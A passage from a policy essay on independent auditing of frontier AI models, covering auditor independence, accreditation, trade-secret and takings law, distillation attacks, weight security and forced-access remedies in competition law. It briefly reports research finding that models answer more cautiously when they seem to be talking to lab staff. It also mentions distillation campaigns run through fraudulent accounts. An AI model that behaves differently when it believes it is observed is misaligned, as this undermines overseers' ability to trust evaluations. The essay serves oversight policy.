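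Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public supervision could do the black-box tests and check security and management. This division is sensible, though the study shows only who does audits in each industry, not whether the audits work. It would also be expensive, as Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. The US testing centre has $10 million a year, which would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing power.

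All four designs allow more than one evaluator per model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to a group of auditors with different interests, none of them chosen by the developer. One lenient or careless auditor would then do less damage.

### Safeguards for a private market

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a private market of auditors with these protections:

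- Auditors disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People wait for a period before moving from an AI company to an auditor, or the other way.
- Auditors can define their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected.
- Companies can correct factual errors but cannot influence the conclusions.

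An accreditation programme would offer several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so a small team could qualify for, say, cybersecurity work without being able to audit a whole company. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accountants, could revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public checks on the quality of audits.

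These protections are useful, but they still allow the developer to pay its examiner. Brundage and colleagues say only that other ways of paying urgently need to be explored. Given the results in Gujarat, a pooled fee deserves a trial before the industry gets used to paying its auditors directly. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from a larger market, but the safeguards are still sensible.

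### The case against official accreditation

An official licence could exclude the people most likely to embarrass a developer. A university lab may be unable to afford liability insurance, a secure building and a compliance officer, and an activist group may fail a neutrality test. If the law treated unaccredited findings as worthless, a developer could dismiss the university team's evidence of hidden errors without answering it.

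Accreditation could also lock in today's evaluation methods. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who they appear to be dealing with. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to lab employees. An embedded evaluator using a staff account could therefore miss behaviour that an outsider with an ordinary account would see. An accreditation rule written a year earlier would not have required evaluators to check for this.

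There may be too few qualified people to fill a list anyway. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team. By that standard, most small evaluators could not audit a frontier lab alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small evaluators form consortia or subcontract work to specialists.

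These objections are stronger against requiring accreditation for all research than against requiring it for audits that a law relies on. Hospital inspectors need a qualification, but newspapers can investigate hospitals without one. An AI law could similarly require accreditation for official audits and leave research access open to anyone who meets basic conditions on security and conflicts of interest.

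### Pressure on the US testing centre

Whoever accredits or assigns evaluators can also come under pressure. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models. In April 2026 the government dismissed the center's new director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

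In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two unnamed former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August.

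Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The reports contain no evidence that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did while the centre publishes nothing.

A public tester therefore needs protection from the government as well as from developers. A fixed term for its director, funding from a levy and a legal duty to publish would help. If the same body accredited private evaluators, a government that wanted fewer critical reports could use it to take away critics' accreditation.

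### A standards body run by the labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the AI industry, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The talks began before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The White House also prefers that the industry find ways to police itself, Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

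Such a body could move quickly, because the labs know their systems best and could agree on common test formats or incident reports long before Congress passed a law. But if it also decided who counts as a qualified evaluator, three incumbents would jointly choose their own examiners, and a critic whom one of them disliked could lose access to all three. They might also set standards that suit their own methods and budgets and put start-ups at a disadvantage. The body would be safer if it wrote technical standards and left accreditation to someone else.

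Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals have the skills to do this and little reason to be lenient. But they would have a reason to exaggerate problems, and they would learn a lot about a competitor's product.

### Are evaluators too close to one movement?

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading labs. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and puts a lot of effort into reducing risks from AI. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

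METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a lab are well suited to testing its models.

The reply about timing is a good defence of the finished report, but it would not apply to a new investigation of OpenAI by the same person. An ordinary recusal rule would exclude that person from the new investigation without disqualifying the rest of METR. The argument about a small community explains why such ties are common, but it does not show that they are harmless.

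Shared beliefs are a different problem from personal ties. An evaluator might be too gentle with a lab because a friend works there, or too alarmed because of a strong fear of AI. Beliefs probably influence the choice of questions more. Evaluators who worry mainly about catastrophe may test whether a model can help build a weapon but not how often it garbles a patient's records.

Choosing evaluators from outside the movement would not remove bias. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems, has clients and commercial interests of its own. A regulator could instead assign two teams with different backgrounds to the same model and publish their disagreements.

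## Are trade secrets and security good reasons to refuse access?

Even if a regulator assigns the evaluator, a developer can object that its models and records are too valuable or too dangerous to show to outsiders. This concern is a good reason not to publish a training recipe or hand out copies of a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to stop a researcher bound to confidentiality from reading test results on the company's own computers.

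### The developers' case

A trade secret loses its value and its legal protection once rivals know it, and a court cannot undo the disclosure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the fullest version of this argument for AI in a court filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). xAI wrote that developers look for good training data that their competitors are not using, and that a rival who learned the sources, their sizes and the cleaning methods could find and fill the gaps in its own training.

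Evaluators can also carry knowledge from one lab to another without disclosing any documents. Someone who spends six months inside one lab and then joins another will still know which experiments failed. The labs have raised this concern with evaluators, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently pass on such knowledge.

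Deeper technical access adds other risks. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, such as its size. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator will have notes on how to get past the safety filters, and a leak of those notes would help attackers.

The worst loss would be a leak of the model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall them. Vetting researchers does little to protect weights that they can copy. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

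### Distillation and intrusions since 2025

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), and traced their distillation campaigns back to at least late 2024.

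Some distillers posed as researchers. Anthropic says they most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. A mandate that accepted applicants without checking who they were would make such fraud easier.

The number of requests does not reliably separate distillers from researchers. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about as many as a researcher would need to look for a one-in-50,000 error in patient records. Anthropic also looks for repetitive requests that concentrate on a few abilities, but such a study would fit that description too. Per-account limits would not have helped much either, because the three campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account.

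Vetting would make it easier to tell researchers from distillers. If a regulator has confirmed who runs an account, what the study is about and when it ends, the developer can watch for requests that don't fit. Distillers depend on false identities and on replacing banned accounts, so they would gain little from a system that gives each team one account under its real name.

Some defences against distillation could ruin honest research. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. If a company did this to researchers by mistake, the researchers could publish false error rates and never find out. A mandate should therefore forbid altered responses on approved accounts. Developers may also have less need to restrict researchers as defences against distillation improve. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses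 against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent.

Intruders have also got in through suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, and had taken customers' names and email addresses. The attacker got no model weights, but the case supports the developers' point that every outside organisation with access is another target.

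Other disputes concern the labs' own staff, as when xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal source code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time, because asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Developers could fairly respond that such disputes are why they want to limit who learns their secrets. But they already risk leaks whenever an engineer changes jobs, and a few dozen evaluators would add little to that risk.

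### What counts as a trade secret

Under US federal and Californian law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses almost the same test. Model weights and training methods would normally qualify, and an unusual combination of public data sources might too.

Trade secret law gives less protection to information that people can learn by testing a product on the market. The EU directive allows such testing unless the tester is under a valid duty not to do it, and US federal law does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. Terms of service can still forbid testing, so researchers would need a safe harbour even if they never saw anything confidential.

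Owning a trade secret does not give a company a general right to refuse inspection. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves intact any EU or national law that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. So in Europe the argument is mostly about safeguards. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, for example, a platform that objects to a data request must propose an alternative.

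### When forced disclosure is a taking of property

American developers have a stronger legal argument, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess other companies' products.

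The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the law did not promise confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and there was no taking.
- From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, companies knew in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. They accepted this in return for permission to sell pesticides, so there was no taking.

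An AI law that set the terms of access before a developer trained a model would resemble the rules after 1978. A law that opened records developers had already submitted under a promise of secrecy would carry much more legal risk.

The Court also accepted that helping competitors can be a legitimate public purpose. Under the 1978 rules, later applicants could rely on Monsanto's data if they paid for it, which removed a barrier to entering the pesticide market. The ruling undercuts xAI's claim that a disclosure law that mainly benefits competitors has no valid public purpose. It also suggests that Congress could openly try to reduce the incumbents' advantage, though it might have to pay for any property it took.

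In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), by contrast, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to health. The lead opinion reasoned that publication would destroy the value of the companies' recipes, and that permission to keep selling cigarettes was not a sufficient benefit in exchange. It said a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying that value.

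The Supreme Court later limited the *Monsanto* reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. The Court treated permission to sell a hazardous pesticide as a special benefit that can come with conditions, but not permission to sell ordinary food. A frontier developer would want a court to treat its model more like ordinary food, but that would be harder to argue if the company had published hundreds of pages about the model's catastrophic risks.

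None of these cases prevents a confidential inspection. The Court explained in *Monsanto* that owners lose their property in a secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it. An examiner bound to confidentiality has that duty, so an inspection keeps the information secret, whereas publication would permanently end its secrecy.

The law may still treat a researcher differently from an inspector. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which xAI also relies on, the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to 120 days a year was a taking of property, but said that government health and safety inspections generally would not be. An evaluator sent by a regulator fits that exception well, while a professor who chooses the research question looks more like the union organiser. American legislators therefore have a legal reason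 to send researchers' requests through a regulator, as the EU does.

### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

The main court case about AI developers' trade secrets concerns California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, how many data points there are and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

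xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague. It complained that developers had no way to mark information as confidential. It also objected that the law reached back to systems released since January 2022, a more serious point after *Monsanto* because developers could not have known about the duty when they built those systems.

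On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI's trade secret claims too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. But Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his view that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", so a company with specific evidence might do better.

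*When Courts Become the Regulator* (Mondaq) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries without suing, which leaves xAI to explain why its situation is different. One possible answer is that the incumbents have less to lose from a vague summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material and data from partnerships. If a summary this broad is enough to comply, it reveals very little to competitors or the public.

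xAI's free speech argument came closer to succeeding. American courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to many laws that compel speech, but a milder one to commercial speech. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning this point, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

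The argument over speech is partly about who benefits from disclosure. xAI says that consumers care only about how well a model performs and that competitors are the ones who will use the information. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use it. A brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for such disclosure laws, partly because they can disrupt large companies' "information monopolies".

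An appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must publish their summaries in the meantime.

A victory for xAI could encourage challenges to other laws that require developers to publish information. It would threaten confidential access less, because a developer can let an examiner use a model without telling the public anything.

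### Protections that fit the risk

Developers can protect themselves against most of these risks without refusing access altogether:

| Risk | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Researchers work through an interface while the weights stay with the developer | The developer controls what the researchers see |
| Documents leak | A supervised reading room without personal devices, and a log of every file opened | People remember what they read |
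| An evaluator takes know-how to a rival | Access only to what the question requires, separate teams for each lab, a waiting period before joining a competitor | Waiting periods shrink an already small pool of evaluators |
| Someone misuses a model without safeguards | Background checks, accounts that expire, monitoring of requests | Monitoring shows the developer what the researchers are testing |
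| A report gives away a secret | Redaction that a neutral person reviews | Publication takes longer |

The interface can do more than pass along questions and answers. The university team in the invented case could write its analysis code using a small practice model and send the code to the developer. The developer would run it on the real model, and a reviewer would check the results for weights or training secrets before the team received them. Other interfaces let researchers read a model's internal activity or retrain the model without downloading it.

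Cryptography could eventually reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor where researchers can run code on data they cannot read. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* concludes that these tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

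### How METR keeps secrets

In February 2026 METR described how it protects what labs tell it. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". An unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can send it requests or read its answers. New staff get one-on-one training in which a colleague tries to draw secrets out of them. METR also restricts the software on staff computers, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and has its security tested at least once a year.

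The policy lists some easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to something, because people could work out by elimination what it does have access to. This is sensible, but it means outsiders may never learn which labs turned METR away. Under a mandate, the regulator could avoid this problem by publishing a register of who has access to which developer.

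METR's staff may compare two models on a specific published test, but they should avoid sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as that no lab has anything close to a given capability. Legislators often need to know whether any lab does, so a mandate should require evaluators to answer such questions in their official reports.

METR's description does not mention a waiting period before its staff can join a lab. A contract might not be able to impose one, because METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in California, where most agreements that stop people from taking a new job are void. The legislature would probably have to write it into law. The waiting period could be short, since much of what an evaluator knows about a particular model loses its value once competitors catch up. Six months would be twice as long as the lead that Anthropic's best internal model had over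 its best public one in November.

Few university teams could afford METR's precautions. If the law required every applicant to take them, it would exclude independent researchers even where nobody objected to their research.

### How other fields handle secrets

The US Census Bureau lets approved academics study confidential records, including data about individual businesses, at about thirty secure sites, many of them at universities. The researchers swear to protect the data for life and can go to prison if they disclose it. Staff check the results before they leave the site. A similar network for AI would let researchers who cannot build their own secure systems, such as the university team, work with a lab's records.

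Inspectors in other industries also see valuable secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says on-site document rooms, escorts and staff screening are routine elsewhere, citing bank and medicine regulators among others. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can cover sensitive displays during an inspection, or ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter.

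Sampling could also limit how much an AI auditor sees. Suppose a developer has 500 internal test reports, and 25 of them describe failures that it never fixed. An auditor who picked 60 reports at random would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one of those 25, without seeing the other 440 reports. This only works if the developer doesn't choose the sample and the auditor can confirm that the list of reports is complete.

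A court has already allowed outsiders to inspect AI training data while keeping it secret. xAI cites a 2024 order in a copyright case against OpenAI as evidence that courts treat such data as secret, but the same order set out how the writers suing OpenAI could have the data inspected on a secured computer without internet access.

### Being copied and being criticised

A company may want to withhold a document because a rival could copy something from it, or because it makes the company look bad. Only the first is a good reason for secrecy. One test is whether disclosure would still hurt the company if no competitor read the document. If the university team finds that a model hides one error in 200, the developer may lose customers, but a competitor cannot use that number to build a better model. A record of how the developer changed its training to fix the problem would help a competitor.

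Some documents raise both trade-secret and security concerns, such as the excerpts from agents' reasoning that OpenAI would not let METR publish after the Hugging Face break-in. Companies have good reason to guard such text, and Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But training a model to imitate another takes thousands of examples, and METR's private report contained only about a hundred, so the number of excerpts cannot have been the problem. An individual excerpt might still have revealed something about OpenAI's methods, but readers cannot tell because OpenAI decided what to remove.

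A neutral reviewer, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle disputes over redactions. The developer would mark each passage it wanted to remove and explain what a competitor or an attacker could do with it. Damage to the developer's reputation would not justify a redaction. The reviewer would have perhaps ten working days to decide, and any redaction would expire after a set time unless the developer showed that the passage still needed protection.

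With protections like these, trade secrecy is not a good reason to keep vetted outsiders from test results, incident records or safety procedures. Logs of customers' conversations also raise privacy questions. The objection about know-how still applies to some extent to embedded evaluators, who see much more than they need for any one question, but hardly at all to researchers who send approved queries through an interface.

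### The real conflict over weights

A developer that has already published a model's weights cannot object that researchers might steal them. For closed models, keeping the weights inside the company is the best protection against theft, but it also makes it easier for the developer to cheat, because researchers have to trust the company's interface. Giving researchers their own verified copy would solve that problem but create another copy that could be stolen.

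The risk of theft grows with the number of copies of a model's weights. If each site had a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, ten sites would have almost a 10% chance of at least one theft that year. A university is also probably easier to break into than a frontier lab. A confidentiality agreement could not undo the damage if the stolen model could help someone build a weapon.

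One compromise is to keep a single verified copy of each model at a heavily guarded site that neither the developer nor the researchers control, so that the developer could not tamper with it and the researchers could not take it away. But a site that held several labs' best models would be a very valuable target for foreign intelligence services, and it would need security at least as good as the labs' own.

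Until such a site exists, it is safer for the weights to stay with the developer. Queries through ordinary customer accounts can expose some cheating on released models, but not on unreleased ones, where a developer would have the most to hide.

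## What can be learned from competition law's forced-access remedies?

Courts and competition authorities sometimes impose a compulsory access remedy, which orders a dominant company to share an input, an interface or data, usually with the rivals it most wants to keep out. A start-up that asked for one against a frontier developer today would probably fail, because several labs compete. But past orders against AT&T, Microsoft and Google show what happens after a company is forced to share something valuable.

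### When American courts order sharing

US law usually lets a company refuse to deal with its rivals, even if it is a monopolist. The essential facilities doctrine is an exception for things that nobody can compete without. Its standard version comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), an appeals court ruling about telephone networks. MCI sold long-distance calls but could reach most customers only through local lines that AT&T owned. The court said that a rival in MCI's position had to prove that:

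- a monopolist controls the facility
- the rival cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it
- the monopolist has refused to let the rival use it
- the monopolist could feasibly provide it

MCI won on this point, since it could not realistically have run a second line to every American home.

The Supreme Court made such claims much harder in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A New York law firm complained that Verizon had mishandled orders from a competing phone company. The Court said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it to decide the case. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, make judges set prices and give competitors a chance to collude. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access.

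*Trinko* still allowed for liability in cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, a company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen ended a profitable joint ticket with the fourth, then refused to sell it lift tickets even at the full retail price. That suggested the company was giving up money to hurt a rival. Verizon, by contrast, had never voluntarily offered the service in dispute.

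### The European line of cases

EU courts have been more willing to order sharing, and over time they have relaxed the conditions.

| Case | What the rival wanted | When a refusal breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| *Bronner* (1998) | A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network | The service is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the rival, and the owner has no objective justification |
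| *IMS Health* (2004) | A data company wanted to use a copyrighted division of Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales | As in *Bronner*, and the refusal also blocks a new product that customers might want |
| *Microsoft* (2007) | Makers of server software wanted the information they needed to work smoothly with Windows | The information is indispensable, the refusal risks eliminating effective competition and holds back technical development, and there is no justification |
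| *Android Auto* (2025) | An Italian energy group wanted its car-charging app to work with Google's dashboard system | The owner built the platform for outsiders to use as well, the refusal could harm competition, and there is no justification, such as a security risk |

In *Bronner*, the newspaper could still use the post, shops and kiosks. The Court of Justice also said that the newspaper had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher as large as the existing network's owner, not just that the newspaper itself was too small to afford one.

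The court dropped the indispensability requirement in *Android Auto* because Google had opened its platform to other companies' apps. Google could still charge an appropriate fee and take a reasonable time to do the technical work.

### Would a claim against a frontier developer succeed?

Suppose a start-up that sells record-summarising software to hospitals asks a court to make a leading developer license its model's weights.

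In the United States, the claim would probably fail at the first step of the *MCI* test. Customers can choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and open-weight models are only months behind, so no developer has an obvious monopoly. The second step would also be difficult, because several companies have built comparable models. At the third step, the developer could argue that it already sells access to the model through an interface, and at the fourth, that it cannot safely hand over weights that someone might steal.

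In the EU, the start-up would have to show that the developer was dominant, which courts normally presume when a company has more than half of a market. It would then have to meet the *Bronner* conditions, because the developer trained the weights for its own use. The start-up's lack of money would not make the weights indispensable if another company of the developer's size could train a similar model.

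The start-up would have a better case if the developer launched its own hospital product and then closed the start-up's account. An EU court might apply *Android Auto*, because the developer had opened its interface to outside businesses. An American court might find the case similar to *Aspen Skiing*. But the start-up would still have to prove dominance or monopoly power, and the developer could defend itself by showing that the start-up had used the account for distillation.

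These claims would be stronger if one lab pulled far ahead of the others. They still would not help the university team in the invented case, because the team does not compete with the developer.

### The Bell patents

The US government sued AT&T in 1949 over its control of the market for telephone equipment. A January 1956 settlement required AT&T's Bell System to license all its existing patents to American companies without royalties. There were about 7,800 of them, more than half outside telecommunications. The settlement also barred Bell from most other industries.

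Martin Watzinger and three colleagues measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents owned by other companies. In the first five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

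The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. A company could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but Bell's local phone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer. Watzinger and colleagues concluded that compulsory licensing works only if the incumbent cannot shut rivals out of the product market.

Their result is good evidence that forced sharing can help newcomers, though citations are an imperfect measure of invention. The ban on Bell entering other industries may also have encouraged companies there to invest. Patents are also relatively easy to share because anyone can read them, whereas a similar order for AI would force a developer to reveal secrets, and it could not undo the disclosure.

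### Microsoft's interfaces

In December 1998 Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission that Microsoft would not explain how Windows computers communicated with its servers. The Commission ordered disclosure in March 2004 and fined Microsoft €497 million. Within two weeks Microsoft paid Sun almost $2 billion to settle, so Sun no longer needed the order to succeed.

Microsoft then supplied documentation that the Commission found incomplete and inaccurate. In 2006 the Commission fined it another €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for about six months. The maximum fine under Illinois's AI law equals roughly two days of that penalty.

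The next dispute was about price. Microsoft first asked licensees for 2.98% of their revenue from the product that used the secret information, with a separate charge for patents. A company with €50 million in annual sales of that product would have paid about €1.5 million a year for the information alone. In October 2007 Microsoft cut this charge to a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for its earlier prices, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

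The order eventually worked for at least one competitor. In December 2007 a foundation paid the €10,000 on behalf of Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows. Samba's developers could not have paid a percentage of revenue or a royalty on each copy, because anyone can copy the program for free.

The Commission had appointed a computer scientist as a trustee to check Microsoft's compliance. In 2007, EU judges upheld Microsoft's duty to share but struck down this arrangement, ruling that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers to an outsider or make Microsoft pay for the trustee. That is a reason for an AI law to specify the supervisor's powers and funding.

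American regulators had a firmer legal basis for a similar body. Under a court judgment in a separate case, Microsoft paid for a technical committee that could examine its source code and question its staff. The court's oversight was due to end in 2007 but lasted until 2011, largely because Microsoft was still fixing its documentation.

### Google's search data in the United States

A search engine improves by observing which results people click, so a popular one can keep improving faster than its rivals. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a US court's finding that Google collects as much data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing would collect in 17.5 years. The gap matters most for unusual searches. According to trial evidence cited by DuckDuckGo's Aurélien Mähl, people typed 3.7 million different phrases into Google or Bing over seven days,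 and 93% of them appeared only on Google.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share data with companies that qualify. To qualify, a company, which can be an AI company, must plan to compete in search, meet security standards and pose no risk to national security. The Justice Department and the states that sued with it decide which companies qualify, with advice from a technical committee of outside experts that also helps supervise the order.

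Google must give recipients a one-time copy of part of its index of web pages, and some of the data on searches and clicks that it uses to rank results. It must first apply privacy protections. It does not have to share its ranking algorithms or data about its ads.

Both sides have appealed, and they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the court to uphold that ruling but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026).

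The parties also disagree about how to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government's proposals go beyond what the court intended.

### The EU's decision on AI chatbots

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission skip much of this litigation. The Act places fixed duties on "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, so no one has to prove that a refusal to share was illegal. Under Article 6(11), Google has had to offer rival search engines anonymised data on rankings, searches, clicks and views since March 2024.

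Google's first version of the search data was of little use to rivals. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that a search appeared in the data only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Each quarterly file still contained around 30 billion rows, but they covered common searches, which rivals already handled well. The data was also four and a half months old on average.

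The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google had to do. On 16 July it decided, over Google's opposition, that AI chatbots with a search function can receive the data. *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google's advantage in search could carry over to its own chatbots if other chatbots could not get the data.

A chatbot or search engine qualifies if it:

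- has operated in the EU for two years, or is newer but has raised more than €50 million
- has had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year
- is free of EU sanctions and of control by a country that poses a serious security risk
- protects the data to EU standards and passes an independent audit before it receives any

Recipients can have the data for up to five years. They may use it to understand searches, rank results and decide which pages to index, but not to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. OpenAI could therefore use the data to improve how ChatGPT finds web pages, but could not train its next model on millions of Google searches.

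On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to let rival AI assistants on Android phones respond to voice commands and work in the background, as AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reports. The order addressed control of access to customers, the problem that had limited the effect of the Bell decree.

Google challenged both orders in the EU's General Court in late September. It argues that the data order would expose people's private searches, including those about their health. DuckDuckGo, which hopes to receive the data, replied in Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026) that an appeal only gives Google more time. Google also asked the court to suspend the data order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*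 (2026).

### Keeping the data useful and anonymous

Google's privacy objection is serious, even though it also serves the company's interests. In 2006 AOL released search records without users' names, and journalists still identified people by reading their searches in sequence.

The Commission's method is meant to break up such sequences without deleting every unusual search. Google must remove usernames, exact times and words that could identify someone, such as full names and street addresses. It can link at most three searches by the same person. Each user's combination of location, device type and language must also match that of at least 1,000 others. If only 12 people had searched for "boiler broken landlord keeps deposit", Google would have deleted that search under its old rule. It can keep the search under the new one because the words are all common.

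Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* praises the final version for raising the minimum group from 50 people to 1,000. It also points out that a combination of common words can still be unique. Recipients must therefore keep the data in a separate system where they cannot match it with other records, and they may not try to identify anyone.

The technical rules may not suit AI data. Anu Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, warned the Commission that its proposed measures might not transfer easily to other cases. One difficulty is that the measures remove unusually long searches. Many chatbot messages are much longer than a search, so the same rule could delete the conversations that matter most.

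The combination of methods is more likely to transfer to AI labs than the particular thresholds are. Filters would have to delete nearly everything to make data safe on their own, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't protect people if unfiltered data leaked.

### What recipients should pay

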